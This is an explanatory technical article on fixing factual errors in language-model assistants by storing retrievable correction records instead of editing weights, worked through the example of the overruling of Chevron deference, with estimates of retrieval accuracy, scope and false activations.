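# Correcting a Language-Model Assistant's Factual Errors by Retrieval Instead of Changing Its Weights

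## Correcting an assistant without retraining it

Retrieval-based correction is a way to fix factual errors in a language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, without changing the model. The operator (the company or public body that runs the assistant) writes a statement of the correct fact, called a *correction record*, and stores it outside the model. When a user asks a relevant question, search software finds the record and adds it to the text the model reads before answering.

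Operators need a way to correct a model without retraining it because the model's knowledge stops at a certain date. Training on a large body of text sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer then releases the model with those numbers frozen. *Parametric memory* is what the model can state from its weights alone, without reading a document. The *context* is the text the model reads when it answers: the operator's instructions, the question, the conversation so far and any documents that software has added. A correction record can change an answer only if it is included in the context.

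*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant text and placing it in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an *embedding* for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software also computes an embedding for the question, multiplies it number by number with each passage's embedding, adds up the products, and ranks the passages by the total. The model reads only the k highest-ranked passages, the *top-k*, so if k is five, the passage ranked sixth cannot affect the answer.

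The main alternatives to retrieval change the model's weights. *Knowledge editing* is a targeted change meant to alter one fact. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), it encodes the new knowledge into specific parameters, which then replace or supplement the model's own. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include edits kept in a separate memory until a question needs them. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples or documents. Its large-scale form, continual pre-training, can refresh a model's knowledge generally, but it takes so many resources that *EtCon* (2025) describes doing it often as impractical.

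### Three kinds of error

Language models inevitably store facts that are "outdated, incorrect, or conflicting" (*DynEdit*, 2026). An operator writing corrections needs to classify errors slightly differently, because the kind of error determines what the correction record must contain.

An outdated fact was correct when people wrote the training text but no longer is. Its record needs a date, since the old statement is still the right answer to a question about the past. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and platform policy. Twelve models scored at or near the maximum on long-settled medical reversals. On recent ones, accuracy fell to 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets had different questions, so some of that drop may be because the recent ones were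 harder. GPT-5.5, a newer model, answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without help, so the problem shrinks as models improve, though facts will still change after any model's cutoff date.

Other claims were never true. The training text may have contained a mistake, or the model may invent a plausible detail, such as a nonexistent court case. The record then needs no date, because the claim is wrong for every period. Few documents repeat an invented case, whereas many may repeat an outdated rule.

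Finally, a claim can be right in general but wrong for one operator. For example, a shop's assistant may tell customers they have the usual thirty days to return goods when the shop allows only fourteen. A record of the policy in the shop's own retrieval database affects only that shop, whereas changing the weights of a shared model would spread the policy to every business that uses it.

### Why operators want stored corrections

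The most obvious advantage of retrieval is speed. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from December 2018, then asked their system about 82 offices whose holders had changed in between ("Who is the President of Peru?"). They did not retrain the model between runs. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% and 4%. The test favored retrieval, however, because replacing the entire encyclopedia removed most of the old claims. An operator who adds one record usually leaves the old documents in place.

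Staff can also read a stored correction, see who wrote it, amend it, or delete it if it is wrong. They can do none of this with facts stored in the weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists the difficulty of tracing such facts to a source, along with the expense of updating them, as a key limitation of models that rely on weights alone.

Retrieval is also an option for the many operators who rent a model through an interface and never hold its weights. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) compared continual learning, model editing and retrieval, and marked only retrieval as usable on a model whose internals the user cannot access. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) had already attached a correction memory of this sort to a deployed GPT-3.

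*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out that retrieval adds delay and lengthens the context when the assistant answers, and that a large index takes up storage. An edit to the weights adds no further overhead once someone has made it.

### The Chevron example

For forty years, US federal courts followed a rule known as *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case about the Clean Air Act. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if it had, the court followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended the rule on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

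Models with knowledge cutoffs before that date are still in use. OpenAI gives a cutoff of June 2024 for gpt-oss, its family of open models. The cloud-storage company Box lists a cutoff of 31 May 2024 for GPT-5 mini, four weeks before the ruling, and endoflife.date, which tracks software retirement dates, lists that model as available through OpenAI's interface until 11 December 2026. An early cutoff doesn't prove that a model gives the old answer, but it does make the model's weights an unreliable source for the new one.

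Anyone writing the correction has to read the *Loper Bright* opinion closely. In it, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "Chevron is overruled" and barred courts from deferring to an agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous". But the Court also wrote that careful attention to the executive branch's judgment may help a court decide, and that courts must respect a lawful delegation of authority to an agency. A record stating that agencies now get no deference would therefore replace one error with another. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. The courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, and in 18 they concluded that Congress had meant to give the agency some discretion.

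Five questions test whether a correction works.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Do federal courts still defer to agencies under *Chevron*? | No, not since June 2024. |
| Paraphrased | Is the two-step test from the 1984 Clean Air Act case still good law? | No. |
| Implied | A wildlife agency has a reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase in its statute. Must a court accept it? | No. Ambiguity alone does not oblige the court to accept it. |
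| Historical | In 2010, how did federal courts treat an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute? | They applied the two steps and accepted a permissible reading. |
| Earlier rulings | Does a 2005 decision that upheld an agency's action under *Chevron* still stand? | Generally yes. |

The *scope* of a correction is the set of questions whose answers it should change. It includes the direct, paraphrased and implied questions but not the historical one, whose right answer is still the old rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), appeals courts applied *Chevron* in close to three-quarters of the cases about agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. Retrieving the record for the 2010 question would be a *false activation*, which may lead the model to describe today's law instead. A correction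 has *locality* if answers outside its scope stay the same.

The question about earlier rulings is at the edge of the scope. The Court wrote that it did "not call into question prior cases that relied on the Chevron framework". Those cases' holdings that specific agency actions are lawful are still protected by statutory *stare decisis*, the principle that courts stand by settled readings of a statute, and reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself enough reason to overrule one. An uncorrected assistant will probably answer this question correctly but for the wrong reason, since it treats *Chevron* itself as good law. A record that mentions only the overruling could lead it to answer incorrectly.

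The answer should say no more than "generally", because the Congressional Research Service expected continuing disputes over when a court may overturn such a decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that its earlier ruling upholding an immigration board's interpretation under *Chevron* remains binding. In Goodwin and Holm's sample, courts settled five of the 91 cases on this ground.

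### The argument in six premises

The case for retrieval-based correction has the conclusion that an operator who stores a record can count on the assistant to stop making the error. It rests on six premises:

1. The search software matches the record to the questions it bears on and to no others.
2. The software retrieves the record even when other documents in the collection repeat the error.
3. When the record and those documents are in the context together, the model's answer follows the record.
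4. The answer follows the record when the record contradicts parametric memory.
5. Answers that depend on the corrected fact change too.
6. All of this still holds as the store grows.

Matching is easy for the direct question but much harder for the one about the wildlife agency, which shares almost no words with a record about *Chevron*. Retrieving the record ahead of competing documents is also hard in this example because so much genuine text supports the old rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts cited *Chevron* roughly 18,000 times in four decades. Any sizeable legal collection will include some of those opinions, and each is a potential *stale document*, a genuine document whose claim was once right but no longer holds.

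A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between two retrieved documents, or between a document and the model's parametric memory. *Uptake* means that the model answers in line with a correction in its context. Ahmed and colleagues found that four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials, which supports the fourth premise. The same experiments cast some doubt on the third. A single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had given correctly on its own, and 37% for a Qwen model. Models that accept a correction so readily may accept an outdated document just as readily, and it is not obvious which one they will follow when both are present.

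*Propagation* occurs when a correction also changes the answers to questions that depend on the corrected fact but don't ask for it directly. For example, a lawyer might ask the assistant to outline a brief defending a new regulation. The outline should argue that the agency's reading of the statute is the best one, whereas before 2024 it would have been enough to argue that the reading was permissible. Some dependent questions are *multi-hop questions*, which require combining two or more separate facts. Answering "Is the doctrine that came out of the 1984 Clean Air Act case still in force?" requires identifying the doctrine and then determining whether it has been overruled.

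The premise about growth covers all the others. As a store grows from one record to ten thousand, its records start to compete with each other. Some will be similar, some will disagree, and some will have gone out of date themselves.

### Putting the premises into numbers

For any set of questions, the share that the assistant answers correctly splits into two parts, according to whether the record reached the top-k:

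P(right) = P(retrieved) × P(right given retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(right given not retrieved)

Suppose 1,000 questions fall within the scope of the Chevron record, and the software retrieves the record for 800 of them. If the model answers 97% of those correctly, the low end of the range that Ahmed and colleagues measured, it gets 776 right. For the other 200, the model has only its weights and whatever else the search returned. If it answers 10% of those correctly, it gets another 20 right. (Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% on one set of questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer.) The total is 796 out of 1,000, or 79.6%.

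Perfect uptake would raise accuracy to 82%. Increasing retrieval from 80% to 90%, with uptake still at 97%, would raise it to 88.3%. The gain from each extra retrieval is the difference between the model's accuracy with the record and its accuracy without it, which is large for an error the model makes consistently. For questions outside the scope, the difference can be negative. If the model already describes the law of 2010 correctly, retrieving the record can't improve the answer and may make it wrong.

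The identity is exact, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers in it. P(right given retrieved) must be measured on the questions for which the software found the record, and those tend to be the direct ones, where the record is also easiest to use. In laboratory studies, researchers usually measure uptake by placing the document in the context themselves. The resulting figure could be too high for implied questions, which are harder for the software to match to the record and may be harder for the model to answer even with the record in context.

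## How a correction is stored and matched to questions

The first premise requires the software to match a record to the right questions. Whether it does depends mostly on what text it compares with the question and how close the match must be.

### Storing a past question with its correction

The simplest store is a table with two columns. One holds a *key*, the text the software compares with each new question. When the key matches, the software adds the text in the other column, the *value*, to the context. In MemPrompt, the correction memory Madaan and colleagues attached to GPT-3, the key is a question the model once misunderstood and the value is a user's feedback.

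Suppose a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 outputs "wood", which only sounds similar. GPT-3 also outputs its interpretation of the request, so the user can spot the mistake without knowing the right answer. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the software saves the question with this explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software compares the embedding of the new question with the embedding of every saved question using *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the best match scores above 0.9, the software adds its explanation to the prompt beside the new question. The prompt also includes a few worked examples of how to use such explanations.

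When simulated users supplied the feedback, GPT-3 correctly interpreted 98% of requests for synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences, compared with 37% without the memory. Filling the prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit reached 80%, and those prompts cost about three times as much. On word scrambles the two methods did equally well (90% and 91%), so careful matching doesn't always improve accuracy.

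Those records corrected misunderstood instructions. Madaan and colleagues also tried factual questions, using a memory of questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly, stored with the right answers. For each new question, the software placed the eight closest entries in the prompt. Accuracy rose as the memory filled, but this is weak evidence that stored corrections fix facts. For a question about where Scott Fitzgerald went to college, the three closest entries were about who Fitzgerald was and where Otto Frank and Derek Fisher had studied. These entries could show GPT-3 what sort of answer to give but didn't contain the answer.

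MemPrompt relies on similar questions needing the same correction, but this can fail. In one of its own examples, a remark about Tom, who hates skating because he has no sense of balance, needs the same feedback as a remark about Jordyn, who wants to improve at soccer, because both are about practicing to get better. The two remarks share almost no words, so a search on their wording may miss the feedback or return something misleading. Madaan and colleagues sampled GPT-3's misunderstandings on everyday ethical questions and traced 18% of them to irrelevant retrieved feedback.

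### Scope and the similarity threshold

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, defined scope in terms of right answers, and their definition also works for a correction record r. Let old(q) be the right answer to question q if the wrong claim were true, and new(q) the right answer given the corrected fact. Then:

scope(r) = { q : new(q) ≠ old(q) }

Scope therefore depends on the facts and not on the model. A question that the model already answers correctly can still be in scope.

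Mitchell and colleagues call an in-scope question *hard* if answering it takes some reasoning from the correction, and an out-of-scope question hard if it closely resembles an in-scope one. For the Chevron record, the question about the wildlife agency is hard and in scope, and the question about 2010 is hard and out of scope. The question about the 2005 decision is also out of scope under the strict definition, because the correction doesn't change its answer.

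Search software can't compute scope directly, so it uses similarity instead. The similarities below, for the key "Do courts still follow *Chevron* deference?", are invented, but their order is plausible. The question about the 2005 decision contains the word *Chevron*, but the paraphrased question does not.

| Test | In scope? | Similarity to key | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
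| Direct | Yes | 0.95 | Found | Found |
| Earlier rulings | No | 0.80 | Correctly left alone | Wrongly caught |
| Historical | No | 0.74 | Correctly left alone | Wrongly caught |
| Paraphrased | Yes | 0.62 | Missed | Found |
| Implied | Yes | 0.55 | Missed | Found |

Each setting handles three of the five questions correctly. An intermediate threshold of 0.7 gets only the direct question right. No threshold can get all five right, because two out-of-scope questions score higher than two in-scope ones.

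Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, varied the distance at which an edit still applied, using 150 facts from CounterFact, a standard benchmark for knowledge editing. At larger distances, edits applied to more paraphrases but also changed more answers to unrelated prompts.

Many RAG systems have no threshold for how well a document must match the question. A top-k search returns k documents however poor the match, so an operator has to add a cutoff or rely on the model to ignore documents that don't apply.

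### Changing what the software compares

If the similarities are in the wrong order, comparing different text might fix it, but moving the threshold won't. One option is to give each record several keys. Scialanga and colleagues represent each fact with paraphrases and implications, which GPT-4 or a human expert can write. For the Chevron record, staff could add a few questions about specific agencies and ambiguous statutes. The wildlife question would then be close to one of the keys, but some out-of-scope questions might be too, including the one about 2010.

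Another option is to search with a guess at the feedback a question needs, instead of with the question itself. Madaan and colleagues trained a model to make this guess, then retrieved the stored feedback that matched it most closely. On their harder set of ethical questions, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without memory, 38.5% with an ordinary search on the question, and 45.2% with the guessed feedback. Better matching therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

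The software can also wait until the model has drafted an answer, then compare the draft with past mistakes. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) does this with a model that writes scripts, which are ordered lists of steps toward a goal. In one script, for seeing an alligator, a person could drive to the zoo before getting in the car. The user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving". The software stores the faulty script as the key and the feedback as the value. When a new script is similar enough to a stored one (the threshold is again 0.9), a second model called the *corrector* reads the new script and the old feedback and predicts an edit, such as inserting or reordering a step. Ordinary code then applies the edit.

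Tandon and colleagues trained the corrector on 843 examples. Given the right feedback, it predicted exactly the right edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a model that saw no feedback. Results improved overall by up to 30 percentage points when a user supplied the feedback. When the software had to retrieve feedback from a similar case, they improved by only up to 7 points in a controlled setting, so much of the difficulty was in finding feedback that fit.

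Matching on a draft might work well for the wildlife question. An assistant that still treats *Chevron* deference as current law would probably mention the doctrine in its answer, even though the user didn't, and the draft would then resemble the wrong claim in the record. But the assistant has to generate a second answer whenever the draft needs correcting, and the check somewhat delays the other answers. Matching on a draft also can't catch an error that doesn't show in the draft's wording.

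### SERAC and trained scope classifiers

Mitchell and colleagues trained a model specifically to recognize scope. Their system, SERAC, leaves the original model alone and adds a memory of edits, a *scope classifier* and a second, smaller language model. For each new question x, the classifier estimates the probability g(r, x) that x falls within the scope of each stored record r. Let r\* be the record with the highest estimate and β that estimate. SERAC then follows a routing rule:

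answer(x) = f(x) if β < 0.5

answer(x) = h(r\*, x) if β ≥ 0.5

Here f is the original model, which does not receive the retrieved record, and h is the second model, which takes both the question and the record as input. At most one record can affect an answer.

The usual version of the classifier still relies on distance. It embeds the question and the record, then sets its estimate g to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings, so g is 0.5 when d is about 0.83. Unlike a general-purpose embedding model, the one used here is trained on pairs of records and questions, labeled by whether the question is in scope. This training can move a paraphrase closer to its record and a look-alike farther away.

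The table below compares SERAC with the best weight-changing method on each test. Each method made ten edits at once. In each cell, the first figure is the share of in-scope questions answered correctly, and the second is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed but should not have.

| Test (2022) | SERAC | Best weight-changing method | Record pasted into the original model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
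| Rephrased questions | 98.6% / 0.9% | 82.3% / 18.7% | 48.7% / 3.0% |
| Harder questions | 91.3% / 2.8% | 50.9% / 45.3% | 27.8% / 2.7% |
| Fact-checking | 87.7% / 5.1% | 60.1% / 0.2% | 62.7% / 1.0% |

SERAC corrected many more answers than the weight editors, although on fact-checking it also changed more answers outside the scope of the corrections. With 75 edits, its performance on rephrased questions barely changed, while two trained weight editors, MEND and ENN, changed more out-of-scope answers than they corrected in-scope ones. The models were small even for 2022 (the question-answering model had 770 million parameters) and the weight editors were early ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's editing methods would perform.

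The method in the last column is the closest to ordinary retrieval-based correction. It uses the same classifier to find the record but gives the record to the original model, which often failed to use it. SERAC's second model solved that problem because Mitchell and colleagues had trained it only on records relevant to the question.

Tested separately on the harder question set, the classifier recognized 98.5% of easy in-scope questions and 85.5% of hard ones. Given the right record, the second model answered 98.7% of the hard questions correctly. Multiplying the two rates for hard in-scope questions gives an overall accuracy of about 84%, with the classifier causing nearly all of the errors. The classifier correctly rejected 96.7% of hard out-of-scope questions on this test but only 70.6% on fact-checking, where claims often differ from the evidence by a single number or date. The question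 about the law in 2010 is similarly difficult because little except the date places it out of scope.

### Storing activations and learned prompts

Some designs keep a separate memory, as retrieval does, but store numbers that act directly on the model's internal processing. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such design. When the model makes an error, GRACE records the *activations* entering a chosen layer, which are the lists of numbers passed to it by the previous layer, and uses them as the key. The value is a replacement for that layer's output, adjusted in small steps (100 in the experiments) until the remaining layers produce the right answer.

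Each key also has a radius. If the activations for a new question fall within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as usual. When a new error lies near an existing key and has the same correct answer, GRACE extends the radius to cover it. If the correct answer is different, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, so that the regions they cover don't overlap.

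Adjusting the radius in this way doesn't guarantee that a correction will reach paraphrases. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GRACE on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After one edit, the model answered 99% of the original questions correctly and kept more than 98% of unrelated answers unchanged on two benchmarks. But it answered only 33% of rephrased questions correctly on one benchmark and 11% on the other. GRACE was safe but too narrow, like the 0.9 threshold in the Chevron example.

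Chen and colleagues proposed their own method, RECIPE, which converts each corrected fact into a *learned prompt*. This is a short series of embeddings that the software places before the question as if they were words, although they don't correspond to any. Three of them per fact worked best. RECIPE also replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the question. Let q be the embedding of the question, r\* that of the best-matching record, and s that of a reference point called the *knowledge sentinel*, which the training adjusts along with everything else. RECIPE uses the record only if

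q · r\* > q · s

where the dot is the same calculation that Lewis and colleagues used to rank passages. A question that resembles many things in general has to match a record more closely than one with a distinctive wording.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the sentinel with a fixed threshold, accuracy on rephrased questions after 1,000 edits fell from 92.3% to 86.6%, and locality fell from 95.4% to 88.6%. Moving a fixed threshold would normally improve one and worsen the other, so the sentinel seems to produce a better ordering as well as a better cutoff. The training also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

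Learned prompts made a large difference on Llama 2. When the corrected fact was inserted as ordinary text instead, the model answered 27% of the corrected questions correctly, the same as with no correction. More recent models don't seem to need learned prompts, since the four open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested nearly always followed a current document in plain text. Unlike plain-text records, GRACE and RECIPE also don't work on most rented models, and staff can't proofread what they store.

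### False activations in a large store

A threshold that works well for one record can perform badly for thousands. For a question outside the scope of every record, let p be the chance that any given record matches it by mistake. If the N records in the store match independently of each other, then

P(at least one false activation) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, the probability is 1% for a store of 100 records, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. Keeping it at 1% with 10,000 records would require p to be about 1 in a million.

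Irrelevant records could then far outnumber useful ones. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions, of which 100 fall within a record's scope, and the software finds the right record for 90 of them. If 63% of the other 9,900 questions also trigger a record, the software would retrieve one that doesn't apply more than 6,200 times. Only about one in 70 questions that trigger a record would get one that applies.

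Assuming independence isn't very realistic, because records on the same subject tend to match the same questions. Suppose the 10,000 records form 1,000 groups of ten, and the records in a group always match together. Each record still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching by mistake, but the share of questions with at least one mistaken match falls from 63% to 9.5%. Those questions receive about ten irrelevant records each, which may fill the entire top-k. The number of mistaken matches also depends on the question's subject. In a store of legal corrections, a question about cooking won't match anything, while one about environmental permits may match dozens of records. The 63% figure is probably too high as an average over all questions, but it could be too low for questions close to the store's subject, which are most of what a specialist assistant gets.

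Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check. On RIPE, a benchmark for the wider effects of edits, RECIPE's locality fell from 99.8% with one edit to 95.6% with 100 and 92.4% with 1,000. If records matched independently at a constant rate, the drop over the first 100 would imply locality of about 65% at 1,000. The decline was much slower, consistent with clustering. On zsRE, a benchmark of simpler questions, locality stayed at about 99.98% throughout. These figures may undercount false activations, because locality measures only changed answers and Chen and colleagues trained RECIPE's prompts to leave unrelated answers unchanged.

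The harm from a false activation depends on what the model does with the record. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) studied AI agents that store corrections to their own failed actions, such as database queries and code edits. Records that matched the task raised one agent's average score by 18.5 percentage points. When the researchers assigned the same records to the wrong decisions, the score was 1.1 points lower than with no records. The agent could decline to use a record, which probably limited the damage.

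### What rerankers and classifiers recover

A *reranker* is a model that reads a question and a candidate record together and scores how well they match. An embedding summarizes the record before anyone asks the question, so it can lose small but crucial details. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two sentences about coronavirus deaths in the United States, one putting them at 105,000 and the other at 111,000. Their embeddings may be almost identical, but a model that reads both sentences together can compare the numbers.

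Replacing SERAC's embedding classifier with one that reads the question and the stored correction together reduced errors. On the harder question set, failures on in-scope questions fell from 7.9% to 1.7%, and unwanted changes to other answers fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. On fact-checking, unwanted changes fell from 24.7% to 7.4%. Using a larger model for the classifier helped much less than having it read both texts together. These tests used 2022 models and only ten stored corrections. A current language model should be better at judging whether a correction applies, but these results don't show by how much.

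With 10,000 records, running the reranker on every record for each question would be slow, so search systems usually select a shortlist by embedding and rerank only that. In the Chevron example, the software could collect candidates with the low threshold of 0.5, and the reranker could then reject the record for the questions about 2010 and the 2005 decision. The reranker can't recover a record that the first search missed, so if the wildlife question scores below 0.5, the record won't be retrieved for it.

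SERAC's rejection rates can be used to estimate how much a second stage could help in a large store. With 10,000 records and p at 1 in 10,000, the first search produces an average of one false match per question. If the second stage rejects 96.7% of them, as SERAC's classifier did with hard out-of-scope questions, the share of unrelated questions with a false activation falls from 63% to about 3%. At the classifier's 70.6% rejection rate on fact-checking, the share is still about 25%. A strict second stage also rejects some correct matches. The classifier that rejected 96.7% of the hard out-of-scope questions also rejected 14.5% of the hard in-scope questions.

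### What to put in a record

Since some records will reach the wrong questions, a record needs enough information for the software or the model to recognize when it doesn't apply. One for *Chevron* might look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Right fact | Ambiguity alone does not oblige a federal court to accept an agency's reading of a statute. | Gives the model the content of its answer |
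| Wrong claim | Courts must accept any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. | Lets software match drafts and old documents that repeat the error |
| Source | *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, US Supreme Court | Lets staff check the record and users verify the answer |
| Dates of validity | Right fact: from 28 June 2024. Old rule: from 1984 until that date. | Separates questions about current law from questions about the past |
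| Conditions of use | The question is about how federal courts now review an agency's reading of a statute. Earlier decisions upholding agency actions generally stand. | Keeps the record from changing answers outside its scope |

The software can search on the wrong claim, filter on the dates and show the model only the other fields. Whether to show the model the wrong claim too is partly a choice about how to word the correction, and the wording can affect whether the model uses it.

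Dates in a record make some false activations harmless. If the software retrieves this record for the question about 2010, the model can still answer correctly because the record includes the old rule's end date, June 2024. The note about earlier decisions likewise allows a correct answer to the question about the 2005 ruling. Records like these allow a lower threshold, though the context becomes longer.

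Pu and colleagues provide the best evidence for stating when a correction applies. Their records describe the situation, the failed action, a better action, the test results for both, and the conditions for using the correction. In their example, a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly selects only those above 18, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The stored correction is to include the boundary age, and it applies only if the request contains "at least". Applying it to a later, almost identical request for people strictly above 18 would make that query wrong.

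On these look-alike tasks, 11.8% of the agent's uses of a record did harm, and removing the conditions raised that to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks the increase was much smaller, from 4.2% to 6.1%, so conditions matter most for the questions that similarity handles worst. The researchers removed the conditions from both the search filter and the text shown to the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much each removal contributed to the increase. The experiment also involved actions that a program could check. An assistant answering legal questions has no such check, and judging whether a condition holds may be harder for a question in ordinary language than for a database query.

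Pu and colleagues' instructions for writing a condition carry over well to factual corrections. It must be possible to check the condition against the new task, and the condition must be one that could be false for a similar-looking task. For the Chevron record, "The question is about how courts review agency interpretations now" meets both requirements. "The question is about administrative law" fails the second, because it is also true of the question about 2010.

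## How a correction competes with other documents for retrieval

A record can match the right questions and still not reach the model if other documents rank above it. Many operators keep everything in one collection, so the *Chevron* record would compete with court opinions, textbooks and memos that present the old rule as current law. The second premise is that the record still ranks in the top-k.

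### What search software measures

Search software ranks documents by keywords, by embeddings or by both. Keyword search usually relies on a formula named BM25, which gives a document points for each word of the question that it contains. With common settings, the points for one word are

rarity × 2.2f / (f + 0.3 + 0.9L)

where rarity is higher for words that few documents contain, f is the number of times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. In a document of average length, one mention of "Chevron" earns 1.0 times the word's rarity, three mentions earn 1.57 times and ten earn 1.96 times, so repetition helps less and less. Short documents get a bonus. A record one-fifth of the average length earns 1.49 times the rarity for a single mention, which beats an opinion that cites *Chevron* in passing but loses to one that names it three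 times.

Embedding search compares overall meaning instead of words, but neither method considers whether a document is true or current. A 1995 opinion that applies *Chevron* is as much about *Chevron* as a record saying it was overruled. For the question about the wildlife agency, the opinion may be the better match, because it discusses agencies, ambiguous phrases and reasonable readings in the same terms as the user.

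### A simple model of the competition

Suppose a collection holds n stale documents that are exactly as relevant to a question as the record, so that their order is arbitrary. The record is then equally likely to take any of n + 1 places, and k of those places are in the top-k:

P(record in top-k) = k / (n + 1), for n ≥ k

If a correction is ranked at random among 40 stale documents and the system retrieves the top five, the chance of retrieving the correction is 5/41, or about 12%. With nine stale documents the chance is 50%, and with 400 it is about 1%. Even when the correction is retrieved, stale documents fill the other four places.

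Real rankings aren't random, since the same question returns the same list every time. The 12% is better understood as the share of differently worded questions for which the record would be in the top five. Documents also differ in how well they match. If the record is w times as likely as any one stale document to take each place in turn, the chance becomes

1 − n/(n + w) × (n − 1)/(n − 1 + w) × …

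with k fractions in the product. For 40 stale documents and a top-5, a record with a tenfold advantage (w = 10) gets in 69% of the time, and one at a twofold disadvantage (w = 0.5) gets in 6% of the time. A large advantage over each competitor therefore still leaves a substantial chance of losing to five of them.

### What raises or lowers a record's rank

Some of that advantage depends on how staff write the record. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that several embedding models gave to pairs of documents differing in one respect, with 250 questions per test. Documents scored higher if they were shorter, had the answer at the beginning, repeated the name used in the question, or spelled that name as the question did. These features often affected the score more than whether the document contained the answer.

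Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features in pairs of documents. In one example, the question was who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeated the title three times but mentioned only the game's reviews, while the other named the publisher in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. Even the best embedding models scored the document with the answer higher in less than 10% of such pairs. The example is deliberately extreme and the embedding models were fairly old, but the individual effects suggest that a record should be short, begin with the corrected fact, and use the name that users type, here "Chevron" rather than "the two-step framework".

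The dates and conditions that keep a correction record from changing the wrong answers also make it longer, which reduces the advantage it gets in retrieval from being short. An operator can avoid this by searching only the record's first sentence and giving the model the whole record. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because RAG software normally splits long opinions into short passages before indexing them.

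Negation could matter a great deal for corrections, because many of them say that something is *not* so. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether search models could rank two documents that differed only by a negation, using questions that fitted just one of the two. Most models did no better than a random ranking, and some did worse. Models that read the question and document together, as rerankers do, performed best. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) repeated the test and added language models as rerankers. It also trained models on one negation dataset and tested them on another, and only a model that read the question and document together carried over what it had learned. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedding models do poorly on questions that contain a negation.

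"Courts must accept the agency's reading" and "courts need not accept the agency's reading" may therefore get nearly the same score. As the k/(n + 1) model assumes, the correction then ranks no higher for being right, though it isn't pushed down either. Rewording the correction without the negation ("courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means") might separate it from the stale documents, but would also make it less similar to questions that use the old wording.

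### Limits of embeddings

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if some question must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n. They required each document in the set to outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. Each set then needs its own question embedding, these embeddings must lie a minimum distance apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many of them. It follows that

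d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. For 10,000 documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 33 dimensions when k is 10 and 1,354 when k is 1,000. When k is 1, it is only four. Since embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more, the theorem is no obstacle to retrieving a single record. It matters more when questions call for many different combinations of documents.

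In practice, embedding models fail well before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The embedding models found less than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 documents, which 12-dimensional embeddings are enough to solve, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the correct documents.

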